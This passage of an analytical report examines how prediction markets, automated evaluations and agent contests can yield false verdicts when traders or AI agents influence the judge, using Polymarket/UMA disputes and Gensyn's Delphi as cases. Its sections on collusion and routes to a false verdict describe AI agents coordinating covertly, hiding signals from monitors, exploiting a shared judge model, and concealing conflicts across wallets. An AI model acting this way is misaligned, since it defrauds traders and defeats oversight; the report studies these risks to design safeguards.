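# Collusion risks when AI agents both bet on and judge outcomes

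## How outcomes are judged, and why a judge's stake matters

A prediction market is an exchange where traders buy and sell contracts on a question, such as who will win an election. Someone must then decide the answer, which determines who gets paid. People used to do both the trading and the judging, but now AI agents trade in some of these markets and language models settle some of them. (An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that plans a step, acts through software tools, looks at the result and repeats.) Developers also use language models to grade other models' work and to score contests between agents. In all these arrangements, the verdict may no longer match the facts if those who profit from it can influence the judge or are the judge themselves.

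Monthly trading on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026).

### A contract that pays $1 or nothing

The simplest contract is binary. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and a No share does the reverse. One of the two always pays, so a pair is worth exactly $1. Many markets create shares in pairs, giving a trader one of each for a $1 deposit, as Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) explain in *SoK*, a survey of market designs. The deposit stays locked until the contract pays out. A false verdict therefore gives one side's deposits to the other without creating new money.

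Traders commonly read the price as a probability. Someone who pays 30 cents for a Yes share breaks even on average if the event happens 30% of the time. Traders who think the event is more likely than that buy and those who think it less likely sell, so the price ends up near a collective estimate. But this reading is only approximate. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites a result by the economist Charles Manski that a price does not determine the average belief when traders differ in their beliefs or appetite for risk. Bettors also tend to overpay for long shots, and *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) lists several competing explanations. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) compared 23 million sports trades on Kalshi with the results and found that prices closely matched how often outcomes occurred in the middle of a contract's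 life but departed sharply from it near the end. A manipulator typically buys under these conditions, late and on the side that almost everyone expects to lose.

At settlement, the verdict becomes final and the market pays out each position, a holding whose value depends on the verdict. The judge, often called a "resolver" or "oracle" in market documents, is the person or system that decides the outcome, and an LLM judge is a large language model in that role. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into supplying a candidate answer and validating it. Kalshi's operator does both. On Polymarket, an outsider proposes an answer and backs it with a deposit, and the answer stands unless someone challenges it. Disputes go to a vote among holders of a separate token, UMA, who may have bets on the question themselves. Once the answer is final, winning shares redeem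 for $1 each. An automatic price feed can settle a contract on the price of Bitcoin, but it cannot determine whether two governments have reached an agreement, so many questions need a judge who reads rules and weighs evidence.

A share in a prediction market pays according to the judge's verdict, not the event itself. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) makes this explicit in its design, where each share pays the fraction of judges who report Yes and traders knowingly bet on those reports. Traders in an ordinary market also bet on the verdict, but implicitly. If a share in an outcome with no real chance of happening still trades at two cents, the price may reflect traders' estimate of the chance that the judge gets it wrong.

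### The same parts in an evaluation or a contest

An automated evaluation has no shares and no order book, but it has everything else.

| | Prediction market | Automated evaluation | Contest between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Traders on the winning side | The developer of the model under test | The winning agent's owner |
| Judge | Operator, voters or LLM judge | Usually an LLM judge | An LLM judge or a panel of them |
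| Evidence | News, official records, price feeds | The model's own answers and logs | The agents' submissions |
| Verdict | Yes or No | A score | A winner or a ranking |
| What follows | $1 a share | Release, or reward in training | A prize, or the next round |

The main difference, shown in the evidence row, is who produces the evidence. In a market, it mostly comes from people with no bet, so a trader who wants to distort it has to take active steps. In an evaluation, the party that gains from a good score also produces what the judge reads. An inflated score is also probably less likely to draw complaints than a false settlement, because the users it harms may never find out, whereas traders know exactly how much they lost.

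### What a false verdict is worth

The conflict of interest is older than AI judges. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) modelled two players who first trade and then cast the "votes" that decide what their trades pay. Freeman and colleagues point out that a human judge who holds Yes shares has a reason to report Yes whatever the evidence, as long as the report might affect the result. Liu and colleagues describe the cheapest way to exploit this incentive. Once the true answer is clear, shares in the losing side trade near zero. An attacker buys them, pushes the settlement the wrong way, and redeems them at full value.

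Suppose the attacker buys n shares at price q and spends c on influencing the verdict, which gives a probability p that the verdict comes out false. Each share returns p dollars on average and costs q, so the expected profit is

n(p − q) − c.

An agent that buys 500,000 shares at $0.02 and spends $20,000 for a 10% chance of a false verdict has an expected profit of 500,000 × (0.10 − 0.02) − 20,000 = $20,000. It has a 90% chance of losing $30,000, the price of the shares plus the spending, and a 10% chance of making $470,000. Any chance of success above 6% makes the attempt worthwhile for someone who can afford the losses. If the agent is the judge, or controls it, it may have to spend almost nothing to get the false verdict, which would roughly double the expected profit.

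The example favors the attacker by assuming that half a million shares can be bought at two cents each. The attacker would need enough sellers at that price, and heavy buying raises the price. At an average of six cents, the attacker would make no profit.

This pattern has been measured in a real market where the judge was not corrupt. In February 2026, Polymarket began offering a five-minute contract on whether Bitcoin would rise, which settled on a price feed at the closing instant. Dai and colleagues found that large orders then began to arrive on the main Bitcoin exchange in the last ten seconds before the close. A side that the market rated at 90% or more just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when one of these late bursts of orders ran against it. In the formula, a share in the other side, priced at ten cents or less, then had a p of about a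 third, before the cost of moving Bitcoin. The feed reported the price correctly throughout, but the traders had moved the price. The scheme did not require AI.

Safeguards work by changing one of the four quantities. The figures below apply each safeguard separately to the example.

| Safeguard | Quantity | Expected profit in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on one trader's holding | n | Zero at 250,000 shares |
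| Trading fee that puts a floor under prices | q | $5,000 if shares cost at least 5 cents |
| Independent review before payout | p | A loss of $5,000 if review stops half of false verdicts |
| Deposit that a dishonest judge forfeits | c | Zero once the expected forfeit reaches $20,000 |

The price floor comes from Freeman and colleagues. In their market, nobody sells a share for less than the fee on the sale. With a 5% fee, a share costs a buyer at least five cents, including the fee. They also suggest assigning judges only after trading closes, so that a judge cannot target a market in advance.

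Some designs replace the fixed $1 payout with $1 times the fraction of judges who report Yes, so one judge in ten can move the payout by only ten cents per share. That is still worth $50,000 to a judge with 500,000 shares, so honest reporting has to pay at least as much. Freeman and colleagues pay judges for matching the report of another randomly chosen judge. They prove that honest reporting is each judge's best choice, provided the others are honest, when the scale of the payment is at least 2n/(mδ). Here n is the judge's own holding, m is the number of judges, and δ measures how strongly one judge's reading of the evidence predicts another's. With ten judges and a perfectly clear question (δ = 1), the scale must be $100,000, of which an honest judge collects half. With a less clear question (δ = 0.3), it must exceed $330,000. Adding judges does not reduce the total paid to them. For a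 clear question, a fee of about 4% can cover that total, even in their worst case, if no judge has spent more than a thousandth of the money in the market. That condition is plausible for a presidential election but much less so for a niche question with a dozen traders.

Liu and colleagues require voters to put up deposits that total at least the possible gain divided by the share of votes needed to decide the outcome. If half the votes suffice and the gain could reach $500,000, the deposits must total $1 million, so that whoever controls the result risks at least what they could win. The proof assumes that somebody appeals every false result and that a second reviewer, who must be honest, then confiscates the right deposits.

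A simpler change was enough for the Bitcoin contract. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling it on an average price, soon taken over 60 seconds, so a ten-second push on the price moved the result only a sixth as much. Dai and colleagues identified 921 accounts that made $7.4 million in suspicious periods over the 79 days before the switch. In the next 79 days the same accounts made $8,000. Accounts chosen for their past winnings would probably have done worse anyway, but that doesn't explain why the late pushes that remained also stopped deciding outcomes.

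### Collusion, manipulation and shared mistakes

*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion as secret coordination that departs from the rules a system's designer intended, benefits the colluders and harms others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes forms of collusion by how the parties coordinate, because each form needs different controls.

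In explicit collusion, the agents state their agreement. For example, a trading agent offers a judging agent part of the winnings, and the judging agent accepts. Anyone who reads the messages can see this. Reid and colleagues warn against training agents to avoid being flagged by a monitor that reads their messages, since that rewards them for finding less visible ways to coordinate.

Tacit collusion produces the same result without an agreement, through incentives, repeated play or shared habits. The standard example is pricing, where each seller's software learns that rivals match every price cut and often follow a rise, so all the sellers keep prices high. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms, which were not language models and could not communicate with one another. In markets with two or three sellers, margins rose by roughly 36%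 after the stations adopted them.

In steganographic coordination, agents hide messages in text or actions that look ordinary. The signal can be an agent's choice of words, the topic it stresses, or the size and timing of its bid.

Collusion differs from one-sided manipulation, in which a trader deceives a judge who gains nothing and would have ruled correctly on honest evidence, as with the Bitcoin price feed. It also differs from correlated errors, which involve no scheme. Freeman and colleagues imagine a poll question on which a tenth of the judges all report the same wrong answer because they read only conservative news. Language models trained on similar text can likewise misread a rule in the same way, and a trader who relies on such a model may profit from the judge's mistake without having planned to. These problems need different remedies. Forbidding judges to hold positions doesn't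 stop traders from deceiving them, and blocking messages doesn't stop two copies of one model from making the same mistake.

### Where cooperation ends

Researchers do not agree on what turns coordination into collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier account by Foxabbott and colleagues, who considered three common criteria: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit at someone's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues kept only the third, because the victim loses just as much if the arrangement is open, and it is unclear what it would mean to prove that software intended something. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) also makes harm central to its definition. The colluding agents earn more than they would if each made its own best reply to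 the others, and a third party ends up worse off than it would in that case.

Rose and colleagues require communication for collusion, which can include watching one another's past actions. They consider agents that never communicate to be merely coordinating or cooperating. Ideally, they would also require that the harmful act would not have happened without the message. They drop this condition in practice because checking it means replaying the episode without the message, which an investigator often cannot do.

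Good and bad coordination can leave the same record. Judges who discuss an ambiguous rule will probably reach a better verdict, while judges who discuss their bets will reach a worse one, but a log may show messages followed by agreement in both cases. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) call this the boundary problem in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*. Shared training data also produces agreement that looks arranged. Detecting actual collusion requires a baseline of honest behaviour, which new applications often lack. Without that baseline, strict monitoring punishes useful teamwork and loose monitoring misses collusion.

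Judging is easier than pricing in one way, because a judge can be held to a standard. A verdict has credible neutrality if it depends on the facts and the evidence, and not on who has bet what. An LLM judge can be given the same case many times with the betting positions swapped and no memory of earlier runs, which is impossible with a human voter. If the verdict changes with the positions, the stake is determining the verdict. This test can't detect a judge that has been deceived or shares the traders' mistake, because it gives the same wrong answer whoever holds the shares.

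### Routes to a false verdict

At least five routes lead from a position to a false verdict, and they differ mainly in what the attacker has to pay for.

- The judge holds a position. UMA voters with bets on a disputed question are the plainest case, and their own votes cost them almost nothing unless the rules put a deposit at risk.
- The judge and the traders use the same model. A market such as Delphi, where AI agents trade and an AI judge settles, leaves room for this. A trader with a copy of the judge can ask it in advance how it will rule, then buy the side that it will wrongly favour.
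- Someone plants the evidence, by creating or altering a source that the judge will consult. The cost is that of a convincing fake. Rahman and colleagues add that feedback loops could form if AI systems write the news, trade on it and settle the bets.
- Judges trade favours. Two agents that grade each other's work can each pass the other's mistakes, and the payment is a lenient grade next time, so no money changes hands.
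- A signal passes from trader to judge, perhaps as an agreed phrase in a submission. The judge then knows whom to favour, and a reader of the transcript may see nothing unusual.

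## Polymarket disputes decided by token holders who also bet

Polymarket has sent disputed questions to UMA's token holders since 2022. UMA, short for Universal Market Access, is a separate blockchain project, and anyone who buys its token can vote. The voters are anonymous, though most accounts treat them as people. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, gives a legal motive for using outside judges, which strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was a decentralized offshore platform beyond the reach of the US futures regulator. Polymarket's newer American platform doesn't use UMA.

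Few questions go to a vote, but those that do can involve a lot of money. In April 2026, UMA voters settled 230 Polymarket contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*, which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation.

### From a proposed answer to a vote

Polymarket's documentation describes the procedure:

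1. Someone proposes an answer and deposits a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the answer becomes final and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. A first dispute leads only to a new proposal. If someone disputes that one too, the question goes to a vote.
4. For 24 to 48 hours, people post evidence and argue on UMA's server on Discord, a chat platform.
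5. Token holders vote for about 48 hours.

A question that goes through every step takes four to six days, and trading continues throughout.

Many markets now accept proposed answers only from an approved list, although the documentation says that anyone can propose one. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that the list held 177 addresses in November 2025, chosen for their record of accurate proposals. Wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. The list does not restrict who votes.

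To vote, a holder must stake tokens by locking them in UMA's software. Each staked token counts as one vote. Voters submit scrambled votes during the first 24 hours and reveal them during the next 24. *DVM 2.0*, UMA's description of its voting system, says a result requires votes from at least 5 million tokens and agreement among 65% of all staked tokens. If either requirement isn't met, the question moves to another round, and after four failures voters can delete it. Everyone who voted for the losing answer, or didn't vote, loses 0.1% of their stake to those who voted for the winning one.

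### Why it can pay to follow the largest holder

UMA relies on the Schelling point, an idea from game theory. People who want to match everyone else's answer but can't talk to each other tend to pick the answer that stands out, which for a factual question is usually the truth. This requires that voters don't coordinate, and UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* says votes are hidden so that people vote independently.

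But the penalty depends only on who wins the vote. UMA has no separate record of the truth against which to check the result, so a "wrong" vote is simply one that lost. Suppose a voter has a stake worth S and thinks that the false answer will win with probability r. Leaving aside the small gain from other people's penalties, the average cost of each vote is

honest vote: 0.001 × S × r

false vote: 0.001 × S × (1 − r).

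A false vote costs less on average than an honest one whenever the false answer has a better than even chance of winning. If that chance is 60%, a voter with $500,000 staked loses an average of $300 by voting honestly and $200 by voting falsely. Even a voter with no bet on the question therefore saves money by joining the side that looks likely to win.

The largest holders have the most influence on which side wins the vote. Hiding the votes should prevent other voters from following them, but a holder can still announce a vote. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), an investigation for Barron's, describes a $12 million market on whether President Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. On the evening of March 29, the price of Yes rose as high as 96.5 cents without any fresh news, apparently because a voter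 with about 10% of the votes announced a Yes vote on Discord. Such announcements aren't binding, so a holder could announce Yes, buy No shares for a few cents from traders who believed it, and then vote No.

A bet makes the penalty even less effective. Suppose the same voter would earn $100,000 if the false answer won, but expects the honest side to win. The penalty for a false vote is $500. The false vote is then worth casting if it has more than a 0.5% chance of deciding the result, and a voter with a tenth of the tokens could easily have that chance in a close vote. The penalty in this example is too small to deter a single false vote when the voter has a large bet, although Polymarket told Barron's that the penalties create "strong financial disincentives" whatever bets a voter holds.

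UMA calls its second defence the cost of corruption. It argues that if attackers bought or bribed their way to a false result, people would stop trusting UMA and its token would become worthless, so the attackers would lose the value of their own holdings. Voters must wait seven days to withdraw staked tokens, which makes it harder to sell before the price falls. UMA concedes in its FAQ that the argument is "probably not entirely true", because attackers could likely still sell their tokens for something.

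The token is also cheap. In May 2026 it traded at about 51 cents, 98% below its peak, and all the tokens together were worth about $46 million. Before UMA rebuilt its voting system in 2023, 18 to 20 million tokens typically took part in a vote. If 20 million are staked today, the 65% needed for a result is 13 million tokens, worth under $7 million. Existing holders could reach that by agreeing to vote together. An outsider would need to buy about 37 million, because newly staked tokens add to the total. That is two-fifths of all the tokens, and buying that many would push the price up sharply.

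### What three investigations found

The Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and Barron's each examined UMA's public voting records in the spring of 2026.

Osipovich and Kessler (2026) reported in the Journal article *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* that no rule stops token holders from voting on their own bets. According to Chepkova, the newspaper's analysis linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power in most disputes.

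Bloomberg looked at concentration over a longer period. Nine wallets had cast roughly half of all the votes in Polymarket disputes over three years.

For Barron's, Devor checked a random sample of 50 disputes from a recent four-month period and found voters with active bets in 36 of them. In every case, those voters chose the side they had bet on.

The Journal's figure of one in five is far below Barron's 36 in 50, or 72%. Chance alone doesn't explain the gap, since a random sample of 50 would rarely be off by more than about 13 percentage points. The figures cover different periods, and the two newsrooms may have linked wallets to accounts differently or defined a bet differently. Both figures could also be too low, because someone who votes from one wallet and bets from another looks like two people if there is no visible transfer between the wallets.

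The perfect match between bets and votes does not by itself show corruption. A person who reads the rules and concludes that the answer is No has good reason both to buy No shares and to vote No, so honest voters would leave the same record as corrupt ones. To tell them apart, an investigator could compare voters with and without bets in the same dispute. If both groups split between Yes and No in the same proportions, the bets probably made little difference.

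UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that these votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". This answers the claim that bettors' own tokens decided the disputes Barron's examined, but not concerns about influence through Discord announcements or concentrated voting power. Since 65% of staked tokens must agree, any group with more than 35% can block a result. Nine wallets with half the votes could probably block one whenever they agreed, but they would need other voters to pass one.

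Some voters openly defend voting on markets they have bet on. One prominent voter known as Scout, removed by the group UMA.rocks over allegations of market manipulation, admitted to doing so regularly. He told the Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point about expertise, since following an obscure question closely takes time and a bet pays for that time. But UMA could pay people to check the evidence without letting them bet on the answer.

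Disputes are becoming more common. Polymarket had more than 1,150 in 2026 by mid-May, already more than in all of 2025. Bloomberg reported that the monthly number of disputed contracts rose from 79 to 230 in six months, but this probably overstates the trend, because the earlier month came just after the approved list of proposers had cut disputes. Barron's compared March 2026 with March 2025 and still found that votes had more than tripled, to 354. Polymarket replied that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a vote in the previous 12 months.

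### The Ukraine minerals market

The best-known false verdict dates from March 2025. A market with about $7 million in trading volume asked whether Ukraine would agree before April to a deal giving the United States access to its minerals. The two governments were negotiating but had signed nothing. Someone proposed Yes anyway, others disputed it, and the token holders voted Yes. The price of a Yes share went from 9 cents to a dollar between March 24 and 25, as reported in The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* (2025). ("Whale" is traders' slang for a very large holder.)

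The voters could have chosen a third answer, "too early", meaning that the question isn't ready to settle. Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54% ended as "too early", 25% as Yes, 19% as No and 2% as unknown. Most disputes are therefore routine corrections of answers proposed too soon, which aren't in themselves a sign of manipulation. The minerals question looked like another premature proposal. The deadline was days away and there was no agreement, so Liu and colleagues use it as their main example of a settlement failure.

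Suspicion centred on a wallet named BornTooLate.eth, which voted Yes. It had about 1.3 million tokens, which made it one of the five largest stakers but wasn't enough to decide a vote alone. Even at the minimum turnout of 5 million tokens, it would have 26% of the vote, far short of the 65% needed. Either the same person controlled other wallets, or other holders also voted Yes. Some may have misread the rules or trusted a large holder's judgement. Others may have expected Yes to win and wanted to avoid the penalty.

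A $10,000 purchase of Yes at 9 cents would have returned roughly $111,000. But *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* reported that no participant seemed to have made a large profit. This makes a bought verdict less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a careful attacker could have spread the Yes purchases over many wallets. The verdict was false on the public evidence, and the motive behind it is still unclear.

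Traders who had correctly bet on No lost their money. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. In at least one other dispute, Polymarket announced that UMA had got the answer wrong, and it refunded traders.

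### Ambiguous questions

Everyone could tell what would count as a Yes in the minerals market, but the standard was less clear in a larger dispute later in 2025, over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit. That market drew $237 million in trading. Liu and colleagues cite it as an ambiguous question because traders disagreed about whether his clothes met the market's definition. More evidence about what he wore could not have settled the disagreement. A vote on such a question can look corrupt to the losing side even if every voter is honest.

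A later dispute was only about timing. Strategy, a company known for its large bitcoin holdings, sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31, 2026 and disclosed the sale on June 1. A Polymarket contract with more than $60 million in volume asked whether it would sell any by May 31. Traders who held Yes pointed to the date of the sale, while those who held No replied that nobody had confirmed it before the deadline. Polymarket then posted a note telling voters that later confirmation did not count, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026). Voters upheld No. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* quotes a trader who argued that the voters had no choice, since UMA must follow Polymarket's rules and Polymarket had changed them.

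If the trader is right, Polymarket itself decided that question. The Trump–Xi market was similar. Trump had told reporters that he had spoken to Xi, but Chinese state media never confirmed a March conversation. At the end of the month, Polymarket declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters changed sides, the odds reversed, and the market settled as No. According to Polymarket's documentation, its notes cannot change the basic intent of a question, but in both disputes the traders were arguing about that intent.

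Conflicts of interest also do the most harm when a question is ambiguous. A voter can then choose the more profitable of two defensible readings without looking dishonest, whereas they would have to explain a vote for a plainly false answer. Such questions are common. In June 2026, a $345 million market on a peace deal with Iran was stuck on whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

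The timing of a voter's bets can help distinguish votes cast for profit from honest disagreement. A voter who bought shares months before anyone noticed the ambiguity probably had some view of the event itself. One who buys the cheap side after the dispute begins, argues for it on Discord and then votes for it is betting on the outcome of the vote.

### Deposits as large as the possible gain

Liu and colleagues propose keeping the token vote but putting much more of the voters' money at risk. Under their deposit rule, described earlier, the required stake equals the possible gain divided by the share of votes needed to win, which is 65% at UMA.

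In a market with open interest (the total value of active positions) of $650,000, nobody can gain more than that from the verdict, so the voters must stake $650,000/0.65 = $1 million. Anyone who controls the vote then has at least $650,000 at risk and could win no more than that. Under UMA's present rules, voters with the same $650,000 would lose $650 if their attempt failed. If it succeeded, they would lose nothing and would collect the penalties of the honest voters they outvoted.

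The process differs from UMA's both before and after the vote. Before the vote, holders decide how much to stake on each disputed question, and a question with too little staked on it has to wait. After the vote, traders receive their money immediately, but the voters' stakes stay locked. Anyone who thinks the result is false can put up a bond and appeal to a second reviewer, a trusted authority outside the vote. The reviewer can confiscate the stakes that supported a false answer and use them to compensate the traders who lost, but the verdict stands, so these traders depend on the compensation.

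Voters can use the same tokens to back several questions at once, which reduces the amount they must lock up but creates a risk of double counting. Suppose a holder with $1 million is the only voter on two questions, and a false verdict on either could bring in $600,000. Each question requires about $923,000 in stakes, so either is safe by itself. But if the holder corrupts both, they gain up to $1.2 million and lose only $1 million. To prevent this, the rules divide each question's requirement among its voters in proportion to their stakes and don't let any voter's total exceed what that voter has, so one of the two questions in this example would have to wait.

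Liu and colleagues prove that no group of voters can profit from a false verdict on a question that passes these checks. The proof depends on timely appeals and an honest second reviewer. If the reviewer has a bet or takes a bribe, the original problem returns with larger sums involved. Voters who control the result could then keep their stakes as well as their winnings.

The proof also depends on every question having a correct answer that voters can find from public evidence. It therefore covers the minerals market but not the suit market, where a reviewer would have no objective basis for confiscating anything. Liu and colleagues suggest clearer wording, named sources and early clarifications for such cases, but leave others to design those procedures.

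An attacker's gain may be hard to estimate. Polymarket traders keep trading during a dispute, so open interest can grow after the protocol has fixed the required stake. The attacker might also hold bets on another exchange whose settlement follows Polymarket's. A platform could allow for this uncertainty by requiring a larger stake than the formula gives, or by stopping trading when a dispute begins.

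### Paying voters to check the evidence

Large deposits don't help if nobody wants to make them. Checking a question takes time, and a voter without a bet gains little by doing it. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a fixed reward for each question, which the voters share in proportion to their stakes.

Suppose a question needs $100,000 in stakes, and checking it takes each voter $1 worth of work. Three holders have $80,000, $50,000 and $1,000. The largest will take part for a reward of $1, but $80,000 isn't enough stake. The second would receive 50/130 of the reward, so the reward must be at least $2.60 to cover that holder's $1 of work. The two then stake $130,000 and the question can go ahead. The third would get about two cents, so they stay out.

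To estimate the rewards at real-world scale, Liu and colleagues simulated the voters' costs for 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets, using the open interest and UMA stakes recorded at the time. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each market under three assumptions.

| Average cost of checking | What it represents | Reward that suffices for 99% of markets |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | A quick check with AI assistance | About $20 |
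| $1 | About 5 minutes of a person's time | About $120 |
| $4 | About 20 minutes | About $480 |

The $750 bond that the loser of a dispute forfeits would cover any of these rewards. But no real voters took part, and the costs are guesses based on a wage of $12 an hour. The required reward rises in proportion to the cost, so an hour of work per voter would raise the last figure to about $1,440. Twenty minutes seems enough to check that two governments haven't signed an agreement, but not to work through a long argument about what "permanent" means.

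The 99% also leaves out 24 markets, just under 1% of the total, in which the required stake was more than all UMA voters had. In those markets the possible gain was larger than the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. UMA doesn't confiscate attackers' entire stake, but an attack would have been worth considering even if it did.

The rewards are low because a few large holders are usually enough to decide a dispute. This is a weakness if the aim is to spread the decision among more people. The protocol would penalize the largest holders for a false verdict, but they would still be the judges and might have more influence than they do now.

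Freeman and colleagues, whose payments to judges were discussed earlier, start from the same conflict of interest as Liu and colleagues but use rewards instead of confiscation.

| | UMA today | Freeman and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a Yes share pays | $1 or nothing | The fraction of judges who report Yes | $1 or nothing |
| Why a judge would be honest | A 0.1% penalty for losing the vote | A payment for matching another judge | Losing the whole stake behind a false vote |
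| What grows with the bets | Nothing | The payment to judges | The stake that voters lock up |
| Who must be honest | The holders of most of the tokens | The other judges | The second reviewer |

In the earlier example of a judge with 500,000 shares, Freeman and colleagues' method paid an honest judge $50,000. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, an honest voter might collect a few dollars, while about $769,000 in stakes backed the vote for about two days. Confiscation costs much less as long as everyone votes honestly, but it requires someone who can establish the truth afterwards, which Freeman and colleagues' payments do not. However, their method would require traders to accept fractional payouts, and current markets pay $1 or nothing.

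### If AI agents hold the tokens

UMA's rules don't exclude software from voting, and they set no minimum stake. In 2025, UMA published articles about its own AI tool, the Optimistic Truth Bot. Some voters may already be AI agents, since a wallet address doesn't show whether a person or a program controls it.

AI agents could lead more token holders to vote. Under the present penalty, a holder who skips a vote loses 0.1% of the stake. If checking the outcome costs $1 of a person's time, voting is worthwhile only for holders with more than about $1,000 staked. If an AI agent can check it for 20 cents, the threshold falls to $200. More small holders would then have a reason to vote, which would reduce the largest wallets' share of the total.

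But many of the new voters might be copies of the same few models. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a hundred independent voters will almost never produce a false majority, but a hundred copies that always give the same answer will produce one 20% of the time. Hiding the votes makes no difference, because an agent can predict its copies' votes from its own. Researchers have tested how accurately language models judge past UMA disputes, but average accuracy doesn't show how often the models fail on the same questions.

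If wallets running one popular model hold most of the tokens and that model is wrong, the penalty for voting against the majority would make a voter who notices the error lose money by voting correctly. An agent built to maximize its owner's return would learn to predict the popular model's answer and vote for it, regardless of the evidence. It could also buy shares in that outcome before the vote.

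Agents would also make deliberate attacks easier. A program can watch every open dispute, compare the price of the unlikely side with the cost of the tokens needed to win the vote, and act in the rare market where an attack would be profitable. It can also divide one owner's tokens and bets among hundreds of wallets that never send money to each other. People can already do all of this, but it is tedious, and reporters found the conflicts of 2026 partly because so many voters hadn't bothered to hide them.

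A ban on voting while holding a bet would be hard to enforce against such an owner. Liu and colleagues' deposits don't depend on knowing who controls a wallet, so they would deter an agent as well as a person, provided the agent responds to losses. They offer less protection against a shared mistake, because the reviewer would have to notice the error first, and a reviewer who relied on the same model as the voters might confirm it.

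## Delphi, a market with AI traders and an AI judge

Gensyn, a company that builds a blockchain network for running AI models, opened Delphi in April 2026. A language model, rather than a token vote, decides every question, and AI agents can trade on the same terms as people. Gensyn's technical post *Building Delphi* says that a "closed loop", in which AI judges resolve the markets AI traders have priced, already runs there from end to end.

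Most of what is known about Delphi comes from Gensyn, whose posts and documentation are evidence of its design but not of how well it works. Gensyn reported "millions" in trading volume, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026), but that figure covers a test phase that began in December 2025 and used tokens that Gensyn's documentation describes as valueless. Neither the article nor Gensyn's launch announcement gives an error rate for the judges or describes a disputed verdict. In *Building Delphi*, Gensyn says it learned from the test phase that a vague prompt is the easiest way to get a wrong settlement, so some test markets presumably settled wrongly.

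### What a market's creator controls

Delphi launched with an invited group of market creators, which Gensyn planned to widen until anyone could create a market. According to Gensyn's *Create a Market*, the creator writes a question with 2 to 20 possible outcomes, puts in some initial money and sets a closing time. The creator also picks the model that will act as judge, lists the sources it should use and writes its instructions, called the settlement prompt. In one sample prompt, the question is whether it rained in Los Angeles on a certain day, and the judge must answer Yes if a weather site shows any precipitation above zero. Traders can see the prompt, model and sources before they buy.

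Delphi has two kinds of judge. Cloud-hosted models, such as GPT-5.3 or Claude 4.6, can search the web for evidence. Local models, such as the much smaller Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, run without internet access inside Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), software that lets others repeat the run exactly.

At first, a market's creator also settled it. Under the April instructions in Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, the creator had 24 hours after the market closed to run the prompt through the chosen model, paste in its answer and select the matching outcome. For a local model, the creator first had to look up the data and add it to the prompt. The market page then showed the model's answer, so anyone could see if the creator had selected a different outcome. However, the instructions included no way for traders to appeal.

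The creator of a market earned 1.5% of its trading volume for settling it, whether the verdict was true or false. On a volume of $50,000, that is $750. Delphi also displays the percentage of markets that each creator has settled, and Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* advises traders to look for a high percentage. But this figure only measures whether creators settle on time, so a creator who settled every market on time with a false verdict would still score 100%.

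A creator who missed the deadline lost the initial deposit, and the April instructions promised traders a refund. *Innovations in Prediction Markets*, Gaspar's July 2026 note for the crypto broker FalconX, describes a different rule, under which traders receive the value of their positions at the closing price. That rule could reward a creator for missing the deadline. A creator who holds 10,000 shares in a losing outcome that closed at 30 cents gets $3,000 if the market expires and nothing if it settles correctly.

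Gensyn has since made automated settlement the default, although some older markets still use the earlier system. This should stop a creator from pasting in a false answer or letting the deadline pass. But Gensyn's *Delphi SDK*, the developer guide that announces the change, doesn't explain who now runs the judge or collects the data for a local model.

After launch, Gensyn can remove a market from its app but can't rewrite the market's contract. It therefore can't change the rules during a dispute, as some traders accused Polymarket of doing. It also can't reverse a false verdict, though it could compensate traders from its own funds.

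### How agents trade

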